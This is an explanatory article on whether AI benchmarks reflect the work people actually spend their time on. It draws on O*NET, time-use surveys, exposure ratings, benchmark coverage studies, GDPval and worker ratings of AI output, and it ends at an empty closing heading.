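# Matching AI capability evaluations to what workers actually spend their time doing

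## What benchmarks, occupational task lists and time-use surveys record about work

AI capability evaluations test what a model can do, and researchers now build many of them from paid work, such as fixing a software bug, drafting a legal memo or reconciling two sets of accounts. Models score ever higher on these tests, but the measured effects on workplaces are smaller than the scores alone might suggest. A 2026 Brookings analysis cited Census Bureau data showing that fewer than one-fifth of US firms were using AI in any capacity. The same analysis found the research on jobs inconclusive. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment fell more among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), using different data, found that unemployment rose less in such occupations. Most studies of single teams or firms find productivity gains,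 though one found that AI made software developers slower.

Some researchers attribute this gap to tests that sample the wrong work. Others think the models are capable enough but firms are slow to adopt them. A job may also contain more than the tasks anyone can put in a test. Choosing between these explanations means comparing the contents of the tests with what workers do all day. The two main public records of what US workers do are O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations, and the American Time Use Survey, neither of which was designed with AI in mind.

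### Benchmark items and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or items, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each item has an instruction, some materials and a scoring rule. In a bookkeeping item, for example, the instruction might be to find every payment that appears in the bank statement but not in the ledger. The materials would be two spreadsheets, and the scoring rule would be a list of the seven correct payments. Where an answer key isn't possible, testers may run a program the model wrote to see if it works, or ask experts to grade the output against a checklist. Some benchmarks require a single answer, while others test agents, which are AI systems that act in several steps with tools such as a browser, files or a terminal.

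A benchmark score of 90% means that the output satisfied the scoring rule on 90% of the items, given the tools, attempts and time that the testers allowed. It does not measure how often such work comes up in a job or how long it takes a person. If 80 of 100 items are drafting tasks and a worker spends a tenth of the week drafting, the score mostly measures performance on work that fills only that tenth of the week.

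Benchmarks consist largely of packaged tasks, in which the goal, materials and success criteria are supplied in advance. At work, a bookkeeper would have to notice that the accounts disagreed, get the bank statement from a colleague, and decide how small a difference to ignore. Getting the statement is coordination, which means aligning with other people through meetings, messages, handovers, approvals and negotiation. Judgment is deciding what should be done and whether a result is good enough, as distinct from producing the result. Whoever wrote a packaged task has already done much of the coordination and judgment.

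### How the Department of Labor builds O*NET

O*NET (the Occupational Information Network) replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, and its data collection has been continuous since June 2001. According to an O*NET filing from December 2023, its users include people choosing careers, workforce boards deciding what training to fund, and employers making staffing decisions. The current release, O*NET 31.0, has 18,838 task statements for 923 occupations, or about twenty per occupation.

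A task statement is one line describing a recurring activity of an occupation. These statements vary a good deal in breadth. The examples in O*NET's *Task Statements*, all for cardiologists, include "Calculate valve areas from blood flow velocity measurements" and "Answer questions that patients have about their health and well-being". The first is a single calculation, while the second could take up part of every appointment. A benchmark item corresponds to a task instance, which is narrower than either statement because it is one occasion of doing the task, such as answering one patient's question.

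The ratings attached to these lines come mostly from workers. According to the statistical part of O*NET's filing, the survey contractor samples workplaces and then employees within them. For occupations that are new, rare or hard to reach, it instead recruits occupation experts, who need five years' experience as workers, trainers or supervisors and some contact with the occupation in the past six months. Each employee in the workplace survey receives one of three questionnaires, and the programme aims for at least 15 usable copies of each before it publishes an occupation. All three contain the same task questions, so the task ratings come from at least 45 people. The programme has used experts more often to make up for falling response rates.

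O*NET survey respondents see a list of tasks for their own occupation. According to the National Research Council's *The Data Collection Program* (2010), they mark whether each task is relevant to their job, then rate the relevant ones for importance on a five-point scale and for frequency on a seven-point scale. O*NET classes a task as core if at least 67% of respondents mark it relevant and its mean importance is at least 3.0. All other rated tasks are supplemental, including those rated highly important that fall below the relevance threshold.

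The seven frequency bins in O*NET's *Task Categories* run from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more". In between, in rising order, are three bins for tasks that workers do more than once a year, a month or a week, one for daily tasks, and one for tasks they do several times a day. *Task Ratings* contains importance, relevance and frequency ratings for tasks in 911 occupations, but it has no field for how long a task takes.

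For matching tests to jobs, the main gap in O*NET is that it doesn't record a task's time share, the fraction of a worker's total working time that the task takes up. Any time share shown beside an O*NET task statement is someone's estimate. O*NET does record how often workers do a task, but frequency is a poor guide to time. A receptionist who checks a door camera for one minute every hour does so "Hourly or more", the top frequency category, yet spends less than 2% of the day on it. A weekly report that takes an analyst all of every Friday fills a fifth of the working week, but its frequency is "More than monthly", the third category from the bottom.

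The same gap affects statements about coverage, the share of occupations, task statements or working hours for which some benchmark has matching test items. Benchmarks could match half of an occupation's task statements but only a small part of its hours, or the reverse, so a coverage figure means little unless readers know which of the three it measures.

Release 31.0 included new task ratings for 205 occupations, but the other ratings are older, and some predate the use of language models in offices. The programme also describes work by occupation, so an accountant in a hospital and one in a film studio share the same task list. The programme acknowledges in its filing that its estimates are not meant to capture all the differences between jobs in different industries.

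### Hours in the American Time Use Survey

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures hours through the American Time Use Survey, which the Census Bureau has conducted on its behalf since January 2003. Interviewers telephone one person aged 15 or over in each sampled household, once, and ask what that person did during a single day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and how long each activity lasted. Coders then give every activity a six-digit code.

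The latest results from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) cover 2025 and draw on about 6,100 interviews. Full-time workers averaged 8.5 hours of work on the weekdays they worked. About 35% of employed people did at least part of their work at home on days they worked. Data are missing for September 30 to November 11 because of the federal government shutdown, so the Bureau gave more weight to the diaries from the rest of the quarter.

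The survey records almost nothing about what people did during those 8.5 hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Technical Note* defines working as time spent on the specific tasks a job requires, but coders do not record which tasks these were. In the Bureau's *ATUS 2025 Lexicon*, the code "Work, main job" covers writing memos, grading papers, reading e-mail, calls with coworkers, attending a training course and surfing the internet. The lexicon divides other parts of life much more finely. Caring for a child of the household has a dozen codes, with separate ones for reading, playing, and arts and crafts. Beyond the main work code, a few narrower codes cover second jobs, business meals, golf with clients and waiting. Coordination has no code of its own, so coders record an hour of meetings the same way as an hour of drafting alone.

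Computer time in the American Time Use Survey cannot serve as a proxy for desk tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Frequently Asked Questions* states that the survey "does not have good data on computer use", because coders classify an activity by its purpose and not by the tool. Interviewers also record only the main activity at any moment, except for childcare, so messages that someone answers during a meeting are not recorded. A finer set of codes would not be enough by itself, because the sample is too small. Even if all 6,100 respondents had jobs and were spread evenly over O*NET's 923 occupations, each occupation would have fewer than seven diaries, and by design half of the diary days fall on a weekend.

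Other official surveys collect related information, but none divides a working day into the tasks on O*NET's list. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey counts the workers in each occupation and their pay. Multiplying the two gives the occupation's wage bill, which is often used to weight occupations by economic size. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they use AI. A few federal surveys ask individual workers coarse questions, such as whether they spend at least half their time on physical or repetitive tasks, and the answers vary widely among people in the same occupation.

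### Exposure ratings

Since no agency records how much time AI saves on each task, economists have asked people to judge it. The result is a measure called exposure: a rating of whether AI could substantially cut the time a task takes. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took the idea from earlier studies of machine learning and wrote a rubric for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Annotators read tasks and activities from O*NET and placed each in one of these classes:

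- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time at equal quality, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: with the model alone, a person could do the task in half the time or less.
- E2, exposure with added software: the model alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

Annotators put tasks that needed image tools in a separate category, E3, which the researchers then merged into E2. Equal quality meant that the recipient of the work would not notice or care about the AI's help. The researchers call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because annotators could interpret it easily, and they set it high because they guessed that real savings would be smaller than the ratings implied.

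They computed three figures for each occupation from these labels. Alpha is the share of tasks in E1. Zeta is alpha plus the share in E2. Beta is alpha plus only half the E2 share, to allow for the investment that extra software requires. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two in E1 and four in E2, has an alpha of 0.2, a beta of 0.4 and a zeta of 0.6. By the human ratings, the average occupation had an alpha of 0.14 and a zeta of 0.46. Measured by beta, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

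These percentages are not based on hours worked. In most of their calculations, Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, but otherwise a task counts the same whether it takes ten minutes of the day or six hours. They note the odd result that barbers have reasonably high exposure.

The labels are also less reliable than their precision suggests. GPT-4 also rated the tasks and agreed with the human annotators on direct exposure (E1) 81% of the time. But GPT-4 and the humans each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, so much of that agreement is on tasks that neither rated as directly exposed. The correlation between their labels was only 0.22 for E1, and 0.65 for E1 and E2 together. The human annotators knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and they often judged an activity without knowing which occupation it belonged to. For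 example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to a casino cashier cashing checks in person and to an online merchant e-mailing a confirmation.

Humans and GPT-4 both tended to get stuck on tasks where using AI would require several people to change their habits, such as meetings and negotiations, and on tasks where a rule or custom calls for human judgment or empathy. The authors also raise a more basic concern that a list of tasks may leave out things competent workers do that nobody writes down. They write that if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people do most of their work, their analysis would be largely invalid.

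Exposure does not measure how much workers use AI or predict that a job will disappear. Brookings points out that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use. Exposure measures also do not fully agree with one another. The 2023 labels are dated because they describe models of the GPT-3.5 generation, and a task that needed added software then may need none now.

### From faster tasks to shorter weeks

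A simple formula connects the speed of a task to the length of the working week. Let *s* be the task's time share and suppose that, with AI, the worker does it *k* times faster. The rest of the job, 1 − *s*, takes as long as before, and the task itself now takes *s*/*k*. The time remaining, as a fraction of the original, is

1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

With *s* = 0.2 and *k* = 4, this comes to 0.8 + 0.05, or 85% of the original time. In a 40-hour week, eight hours of the task become two, and the week shrinks to 34 hours. Further gains in speed save little more time. If the AI did the task instantly, the week would still be 32 hours, two fewer than at four times the speed.

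The formula shows how much time is saved but not how that time is then used. The worker may take on more work, or the six hours may become slack, which is paid time or capacity that no task fills, including idle time, waiting and reserve for the unexpected.

The value of *k* has to include the time the worker spends instructing the AI and checking its output. If a document took four hours to write by hand, and the AI drafts it in seconds but the worker needs an hour to correct it, *k* is about 4. If checking and correcting take longer than doing the task without AI, *k* falls below 1 and the worker's week gets longer.

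An E1 label amounts to a guess that *k* is at least 2, and it doesn't specify *s*. That is a serious omission, because the time saved depends heavily on *s*. If the task in the example takes 5% of the week instead of 20%, the same fourfold speed-up saves an hour and a half instead of six hours.

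## The view that benchmarks test the wrong kinds of work

How much time AI saves depends on which tasks it speeds up, and some researchers think benchmarks test the wrong ones. They argue that scores rise fastest where tests are easy to write and a computer can mark them, mostly in programming and mathematics, while most people work in other fields. The headline on *AI Agents for Human Work*, the website of a Carnegie Mellon and Stanford project, is that agent benchmarks focus on programming "while 92.4% of human employment lies elsewhere". Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, call the mismatch between benchmarks and economic tasks a central reason why AI's economic impact remains unclear even though its capabilities are clear.

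This view makes two claims. The first is that coding tests don't measure most of the work in the labour market, even when models score highly on them. The second is that companies improve what they measure, so models end up worse at the work nobody tests. The first claim could be true without the second if models turned out to be good at legal work that no benchmark had covered.

### How Wang and colleagues matched benchmarks to jobs

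The most detailed evidence comes from *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind that website. The team collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 items in total. Each benchmark had to put the AI in an interactive environment, such as a web browser or a desktop, and include at least some items that correspond to real work. One example is SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in existing software projects.

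They then built two classification trees from O*NET. The domain tree starts with 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and branches into occupations and then task statements. It has 743 occupations and 5,806 task statements that involve computer use. The skill tree uses O*NET's list of work activities, which has four broad categories (information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others) and 41 activities at its finest level. A "skill" in this study is a kind of activity, such as "Getting Information", not a personal ability.

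OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the items to branches of the tree. It received each item's instruction and the whole tree, then listed every branch that applied. For instance, it put an item about checking how a company had categorised its expenses under both "business and financial operations" and "office and administrative support".

Many benchmarks contain thousands of near-identical items, so the researchers sampled each benchmark in batches of five items and stopped when new batches added little coverage. This reduced the total to 10,288 items. WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, went from 16,833 items to 300. The researchers reran the stopping rule on 500 random orderings to check that the order of the items didn't matter much.

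Their formula for coverage is

coverage = distinct branches that the items reach ÷ all branches in the tree

By this formula, the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree, which is exactly 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities. The calculation therefore seems to stop at that level of detail, and a single item seems to be enough for a whole job family to count as covered. This standard is much looser than coverage of task statements or working hours, and the number of items in each job family is more informative.

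People also checked GPT-5's labels. According to the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 randomly chosen items, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. An appendix instead describes three graduate students reviewing 20 items from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. Both versions imply that roughly one label in ten was wrong or disputed. Many of the disputes came from vague instructions, such as "build a music recommendation system", which could be media work or programming. Errors at this rate could not produce the imbalance the study found in favour of computing, but they could matter for job families with only a few dozen items.

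### Where the items fall

Wang and colleagues count 19,179 benchmark items across all job families. Computer and mathematical work accounts for 8,622 of them, according to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, which took the number from one of the study's charts. That is 45% of the total. The total is larger than the sample, apparently because an item that fits several families counts once in each.

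Wang and colleagues put computer and mathematical jobs at 7.6% of US employment, but their own chart shows 5.2 million workers in these jobs, which would be 7.6% of only 68 million. The US has more than twice that many workers. Wan and colleagues cite the same research for a share of 3.5%, which fits the 5.2 million much better. The 7.6% may be a share of digital work only. With either figure, computing's share of benchmarks is several times its share of jobs. Office and administrative support, by comparison, employs 18.2 million people.

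One objection to this view is that agents work on computers, while many jobs are physical. To account for this, Wang and colleagues used another language model, Anthropic's Claude, to label each task statement as digital or physical, then calculated the digital share of each job family. Three families were mostly digital but had very few test items.

| Job family | Digital share of tasks | Share of benchmark items | Approximate number of items |
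|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 270 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 130 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 60 |

The digital shares are probably too high. Claude's instructions allowed only two answers, digital or physical. Settling a dispute between two employees is neither, but a model that has to choose may well label it digital. The 88% figure for managers therefore does not mean that they could do 88% of their work at a keyboard. It is also not a share of their hours, because O*NET does not record how long tasks take.

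Benchmark items in the skill tree similarly cluster on "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", which Wang and colleagues report make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment respectively. "Working with Computers" alone has 6,840 items, while "Guiding and Motivating Subordinates" has none. Benchmarks generally do little to test interaction with others, although it is part of most jobs.

Those two percentages are weighted by importance, not by hours. For each activity, the researchers multiplied the number of workers in an occupation by O*NET's rating of how important the activity is there, then added up the results. An occupation with 100,000 workers and an importance weight of 0.8 contributes 80,000 to the activity's total, however long the activity takes. The percentages are small partly because the total is divided among 41 activities. An even split would give each one 2.4%, so working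 with computers is about average and getting information is above average. These two activities aren't marginal, but benchmark designers have devoted a very large share of their items to them and left out most of the work that involves other people.

Even within programming, the tests cover a narrow range of work. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI examined SWE-bench Verified, a widely used selection of SWE-bench items. Most of the items are small, clearly described fixes to Python code, and more than 80% come from five software projects. Epoch AI considered it one of the best tests of AI coding, but concluded that it does not capture the full range of a software engineer's work.

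Many items are also simpler than the work they resemble. Wang and colleagues found that 27.0% of the items in their sample needed only one of the 41 activities, and 8.5% spanned more than three job families. They distinguish an item's relevance, meaning it belongs to some line of work, from its representativeness, meaning it has the scope and context of that work in practice.

In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard to one sector. They drew up criteria from the literature on public administration and screened more than 1,300 benchmark papers with the help of a language model. No benchmark met all the criteria, but one criterion was that the benchmark be specific to the public sector, which any general benchmark fails by design.

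### How complex a task agents can finish alone

Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the tested work agents could do without help. They used the number of steps in a task as a common scale of difficulty. A language model reads the record of an agent's clicks and keystrokes and groups them into meaningful steps. One run of clicks might become "adjust title fonts and sizes", and another "switch between colour themes". Together they form the larger task "edit layout and theme", which has a complexity of 2 because it contains two of the smallest steps.

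On this scale, opening a particular section of an online dictionary has a complexity of 1, filling in a PDF form with calculated tax credits and checking it has a complexity of 12, and implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm has a complexity of 14.

An agent's autonomy is then the highest complexity at which it succeeds often enough:

autonomy = max { *k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H* }

SR(*k*) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity *k*, and *H* is the success rate that the user requires. Suppose an agent completes 95% of tasks at complexity 3, 85% at complexity 6 and 60% at complexity 9. A user who requires an 80% success rate would put the agent's autonomy at 6, and one who requires only 50% would put it at 9. If a task is too complex for the agent to achieve the required success rate, the researchers recommend splitting it into smaller parts for the agent.

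By this measure, success rates in published records of agents at work fell sharply as complexity rose, even in software engineering. Outside computing, business and office work, the benchmarks had few or no tasks above complexity 6, so they couldn't show how agents would do on longer work. Agents did best on self-contained activities and had trouble finding information and coordinating with others even when the tasks were simple.

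The measure has some limits for studying jobs. Wang and colleagues counted steps rather than human completion time because time depends on who does the task. But a step can take ten seconds or an afternoon, so a complexity score can't be converted into a share of working time. The scale also omits how much the steps depend on one another and how much the situation changes during the task. The researchers consider both to be parts of complexity but could not estimate them from task descriptions. Both are major reasons coordination is hard. As a check, the researchers asked a language model whether tasks one level up were more complex, and its answers matched the scale in 82.6% of comparisons.

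They draw three principles for benchmark design from these results. Benchmarks should cover neglected digital work such as management and law, or aim for breadth across job families and activities. Tasks should combine different kinds of work, as real jobs do. Testers should also score intermediate steps, because a single pass or fail at the end doesn't show where an agent went wrong.

### Why designers chose tasks that are easy to check

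Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to designers favouring fields where they could easily write clear instructions and verify the results. They infer this from the pattern of items and did not ask the designers, but people who build benchmarks give much the same explanation.

Until recently, a typical reasoning benchmark consisted of text-only questions that were easy to grade and that a human expert could answer within several hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this design obsolete because models now answer most such questions correctly. Dropping any one of these conditions makes a benchmark slower and more expensive to build.

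Grading is a large part of the expense. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the research engineer Tom Adamczewski said that human grading would once have been "ludicrous", since benchmarks had around a thousand items and people's time was too costly. Designers of law or consulting benchmarks can avoid human grading by writing a detailed checklist for a language model to apply. For example, a task might be to decide whether a data breach violated European privacy law, with points for discussing particular clauses of a contract. But an expert still has to spend time working out in advance what a good answer contains.

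Realistic items are also expensive to write. Wan and colleagues estimate that the items in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark built by professionals from 44 occupations, cost more than $500,000 to produce. They put the cost of their own items, which came from public chat records and language models, at under $1,000. They acknowledge that GDPval's items are better and more closely tied to what workers deliver.

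*The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, a discussion of a 2025 Epoch AI essay, suggests that one reason benchmarks differ from real work is that researchers underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2016, people working on language models tended not to think the models could do economically useful tasks, so they may have deliberately built simple, cheap proxies for real work.

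The ease of marking coding answers automatically could also affect what models learn. Wang and colleagues describe benchmarks as a main driver of agent development because they shape the tasks that agents train on. A program that can mark a coding answer can also reward a model for getting it right, thousands of times over. Nobody has a comparable program for deciding whether a manager handled a reorganisation well. This is the best argument for the claim that benchmarks influence AI development, and it doesn't depend on companies caring about benchmark rankings.

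### What skewed tests can still reveal about other work

Counting benchmark items by job family may understate how much programming ability helps with other kinds of work. Most kinds of office work use software, and an agent that can write code can also clean up a spreadsheet or reconcile two sets of accounts. Wang and colleagues accept that better software engineering could speed up other work, but they argue that general programming tests still miss much of what is particular to each field.

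Because they include only agent benchmarks, some fields also look less tested than they are. They note in an appendix that many neglected fields already have good tests of single-step tasks, such as classifying a document or writing a short passage. However, these tests cover parts of a job rather than a whole piece of work.

Evidence from actual use is ambiguous. The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development made up nearly 50% of the actions that agents took with tools through the company's public API. No other industry accounted for more than a few per cent. This could mean that the models are much better at programming, as the development claim implies. But programmers may also have adopted agents first because they are used to new tools and can test the output quickly. Tasks that are easy to check are easier to benchmark, easier to train on and safer to delegate.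 Because software has all three advantages, its large share of agent use doesn't show which one matters most.

A more basic objection is that a test can be informative without being a representative sample of the work. An eye chart doesn't resemble a road, but it helps identify people who shouldn't drive. If performance on coding tests and office work depends on the same underlying ability, coding scores would also be evidence of how well a model does office work.

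Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested a version of this idea on a public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks. Zhu classed four of them as economic because they stand in for paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79. Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the average of the other eleven, which explained 77% of the variation. The economic benchmarks also didn't form a separate group under the statistical rule that Zhu had fixed in advance.

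These correlations are strong partly because newer models tend to do better at everything. Release date and model scale alone explained 46% of the variation in the economic scores. The eleven predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks, so the result does not show how well academic and coding tests alone predict economic scores. Zhu had no measure of performance in a real workplace.

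Even a perfect correlation between scores on two tests wouldn't show that any model is good enough for the job. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on a coding test, and 5%, 10% and 15% on a legal one. The coding test ranks them correctly for legal work, but the best of them still fails 85% of the legal items. The correlation helps a buyer choose between the models, but whether a worker saves time depends on how well the chosen model does the work.

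Wan and colleagues believe benchmarks are misaligned, but their evidence supports both sides. They built tests for a range of O*NET work activities and found that ten models ranked similarly across them, including on activities for which they had found too few real user queries to build a test. This suggests that a narrow set of tests can rank models fairly well. But their tests for specific occupations predicted models' GDPval scores better than general benchmarks did, so matching the test to the work has some benefit.

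Another reply is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, but that this may not matter for long. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) describes a "messiness tax", the drop in performance when models move from well-defined tests to real work, and suggests that it may be a constant factor. For example, the tax might cut the length of task a model can handle to a quarter of what benchmarks indicate. If that length doubles at regular intervals, real-world ability stays two doublings behind the benchmarks but grows just as fast. The essay leaves open whether the tax is constant, since it could also slow the growth.

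People who build benchmarks disagree about how much the tests are to blame for the gap. On the Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, argued that a high score was only ever evidence that a model can do similar tasks, and that people had expected too much. Burnham also considers coding agents useful well beyond the tasks in public benchmarks, though this may be because companies train on many tasks that outsiders never see. Adamczewski was less comfortable and, if told in 2020 that AI would answer half of a set of very hard graduate-level science questions, would have predicted much larger economic effects than the ones that followed. This suggests to Adamczewski that long, complex work in any field may be inherently hard to turn into a benchmark.

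The measurement claim holds up well against these objections. Coding scores alone cannot show how good a model is at management or law. The development claim is weaker, at least for packaged tasks. Burnham reports that by May 2026 models were close to the maximum score on GDPval, which covers dozens of occupations outside software. If models do this well once someone writes the tests, a lack of tests cannot be the main reason they have had little effect on those occupations.

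## The view that AI can already do much of the work and adoption is slow

High scores on tests outside software suggest another explanation for AI's limited effect on workplaces. Models may already be able to do a good deal of office work, but most workers don't yet use them for most of their tasks. On this view, the effects will come as people learn the tools and firms reorganize work around them. Supporters point to tests in which models match or beat professionals, and to surveys showing that many workers don't use AI for tasks where their colleagues do. They also cite electricity and computers, which took decades to change how firms worked.

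### How OpenAI built GDPval

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is central to this argument because it compares models with people doing the same job. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built it to measure capability directly, since adoption rates and growth figures lag behind what models can do.

In each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest wage bills. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks were digital, as labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4o and weighted by O*NET's ratings for relevance, importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year and include compliance officers and concierges. Like the digital shares that Wang and colleagues calculated, the 60% is not a share of working hours.

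Professionals from these occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or photographs, and a deliverable that the professional produced. Other professionals reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which would take a professional about seven hours each on average, though a few would take weeks. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and used them for its first results.

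GDPval differs from most benchmarks in its grading. A grader from the task's occupation receives the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a professional, and ranks the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour. The researchers ran every model three times on each task and had three people grade each output, for nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which graders considered its work better than the professional's (a win) or as good (a tie).

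Graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so any single verdict is noisy, though much of this averages out over 2,000 comparisons.

### GDPval scores since 2025

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with 47.6% wins or ties. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the better deliverable 39.0% of the time and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. Models lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues asked another group of experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, and these experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were catastrophic, a category that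 covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, below GPT-5.5, so differences of two or three points near the top probably mean little.

These percentages slightly overstate the model's performance because they count ties as wins. Suppose graders compared two equally good professionals and called a fifth of the pairs ties. Each professional would win 40% and tie 20%, for a score of 60%. Parity is therefore somewhere above 50%, so 47.6% was further below parity than it looks. The 84.9% score is well above parity for any plausible number of ties.

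OpenAI has since reported GDPval differently. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results on a variant, GDPval-AA v2, as Elo ratings, which rank models against one another. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 1,748 and GPT-5.5 1,494, which on the usual Elo scale means that the newer model's work would be preferred about four times in five. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) have no GDPval score. The April figures therefore remain the useful comparison with professionals, although the models have improved since.

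GDPval consists of packaged tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues say they excluded work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. In one experiment they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find a figure in the reference files. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

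### What a GDPval score means for working time

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying a model first. The professional asks the model for a deliverable, reviews it and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. With *M* for the model's time, *R* for the review, *H* for the time the task takes a person and *w* for the model's win rate, the expected time is

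*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

On the 220 tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the model's output took 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and won 39% of the time. If the professional reviews each output and redoes the task when the model loses, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced a deliverable 90 times faster than a person, but a professional using it would finish only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o the speedup was 0.87, which means that trying the model first made the work slower.

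The speed-up is much larger with better models. If *w* rises to 0.85, roughly GPT-5.5's rate of wins or ties, and the times in the formula stay the same, the expected time falls to about 174 minutes, a speed-up of 2.3. Even a model that never lost would give a speed-up of only about 3.6, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing its work. These estimates are rough. The real savings could be larger, because reviewers get faster as they become familiar with a task and a professional can often repair a weak draft without starting again. But the formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses, which in some fields could outweigh the gains from many successful tasks.

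### Workers' ratings of AI output on thousands of tasks

GDPval covers 44 occupations in some depth. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from a group at MIT, covers a much wider range of work but tested models only on written answers of up to 700 words. The study collected more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on 6,648 O*NET tasks from almost every part of the labour market.

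They first had GPT-4 screen the tasks in O*NET and kept those on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. For each remaining task they wrote up to two task instances, 12,078 in all, and gave each instance to five of the 41 models in the study. People with experience of the work then checked that the instance was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated each output from 1 to 9 as a manager would. A 7 means the output is minimally sufficient and usable without edits, an 8 means it matches the average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than the average worker's.

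Across all models and tasks, 60% of outputs were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. These averages include small and old models. The best models at each date did better, improving from about 60% to over 70% on 90-minute tasks between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

Success fell only slowly as tasks got longer. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all the ratings is

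log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

Mertens and colleagues' results imply a success rate of about 68% on a ten-minute task, 62% on a 100-minute task and 55% on a 1,000-minute task, which is roughly two working days. METR, a group that tests AI systems on software and research tasks, found a much steeper decline. With METR's slope of −1.08, a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks would succeed on only about 34% of tasks ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations, including errors in workers' time estimates, and thought the most plausible was that the two groups tested different kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with a definite answer, such as finding a subtle bug, while there are many ways to write an acceptable report or lesson plan.

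Success rates fell only slowly as tasks got longer, which supports the view that capability is broad. If models failed at everything longer than an hour, employers would have little reason to reorganise work around them. But the gentle slope also means that models weren't very reliable on short tasks. Even at the end of the study period, the best models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about five minutes. A worker who gets a usable result 70% of the time still has to identify the 30% of results that aren't usable.

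Results by job family give little sign that the concentration of benchmarks on programming has left models incapable elsewhere. Computer and mathematical tasks, which dominate the agent benchmarks, had a success rate of 55.6%. The rate was 56.0% for management tasks, which those benchmarks barely cover, and 63.9% for office and administrative tasks. Legal work was lowest at 49.8%. The comparison isn't quite fair to computing, since its tasks took people 20 hours on average, against three for office work, and the models had to answer in text without running code.

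Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, the best models will succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks at the minimally sufficient level by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. The newest models they tested date from the third quarter of 2025, so the study provides no direct evidence about the 2026 models that did so well on GDPval.

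The design also favours the models in some respects. Every instance had to contain all the information needed, and the models did not have to open a file, use a company's software or ask a colleague a question. The screening removed tasks with little potential for AI, so a 60% success rate on the remaining tasks does not mean that AI can do 60% of human work.

### Twelve accountants against Claude

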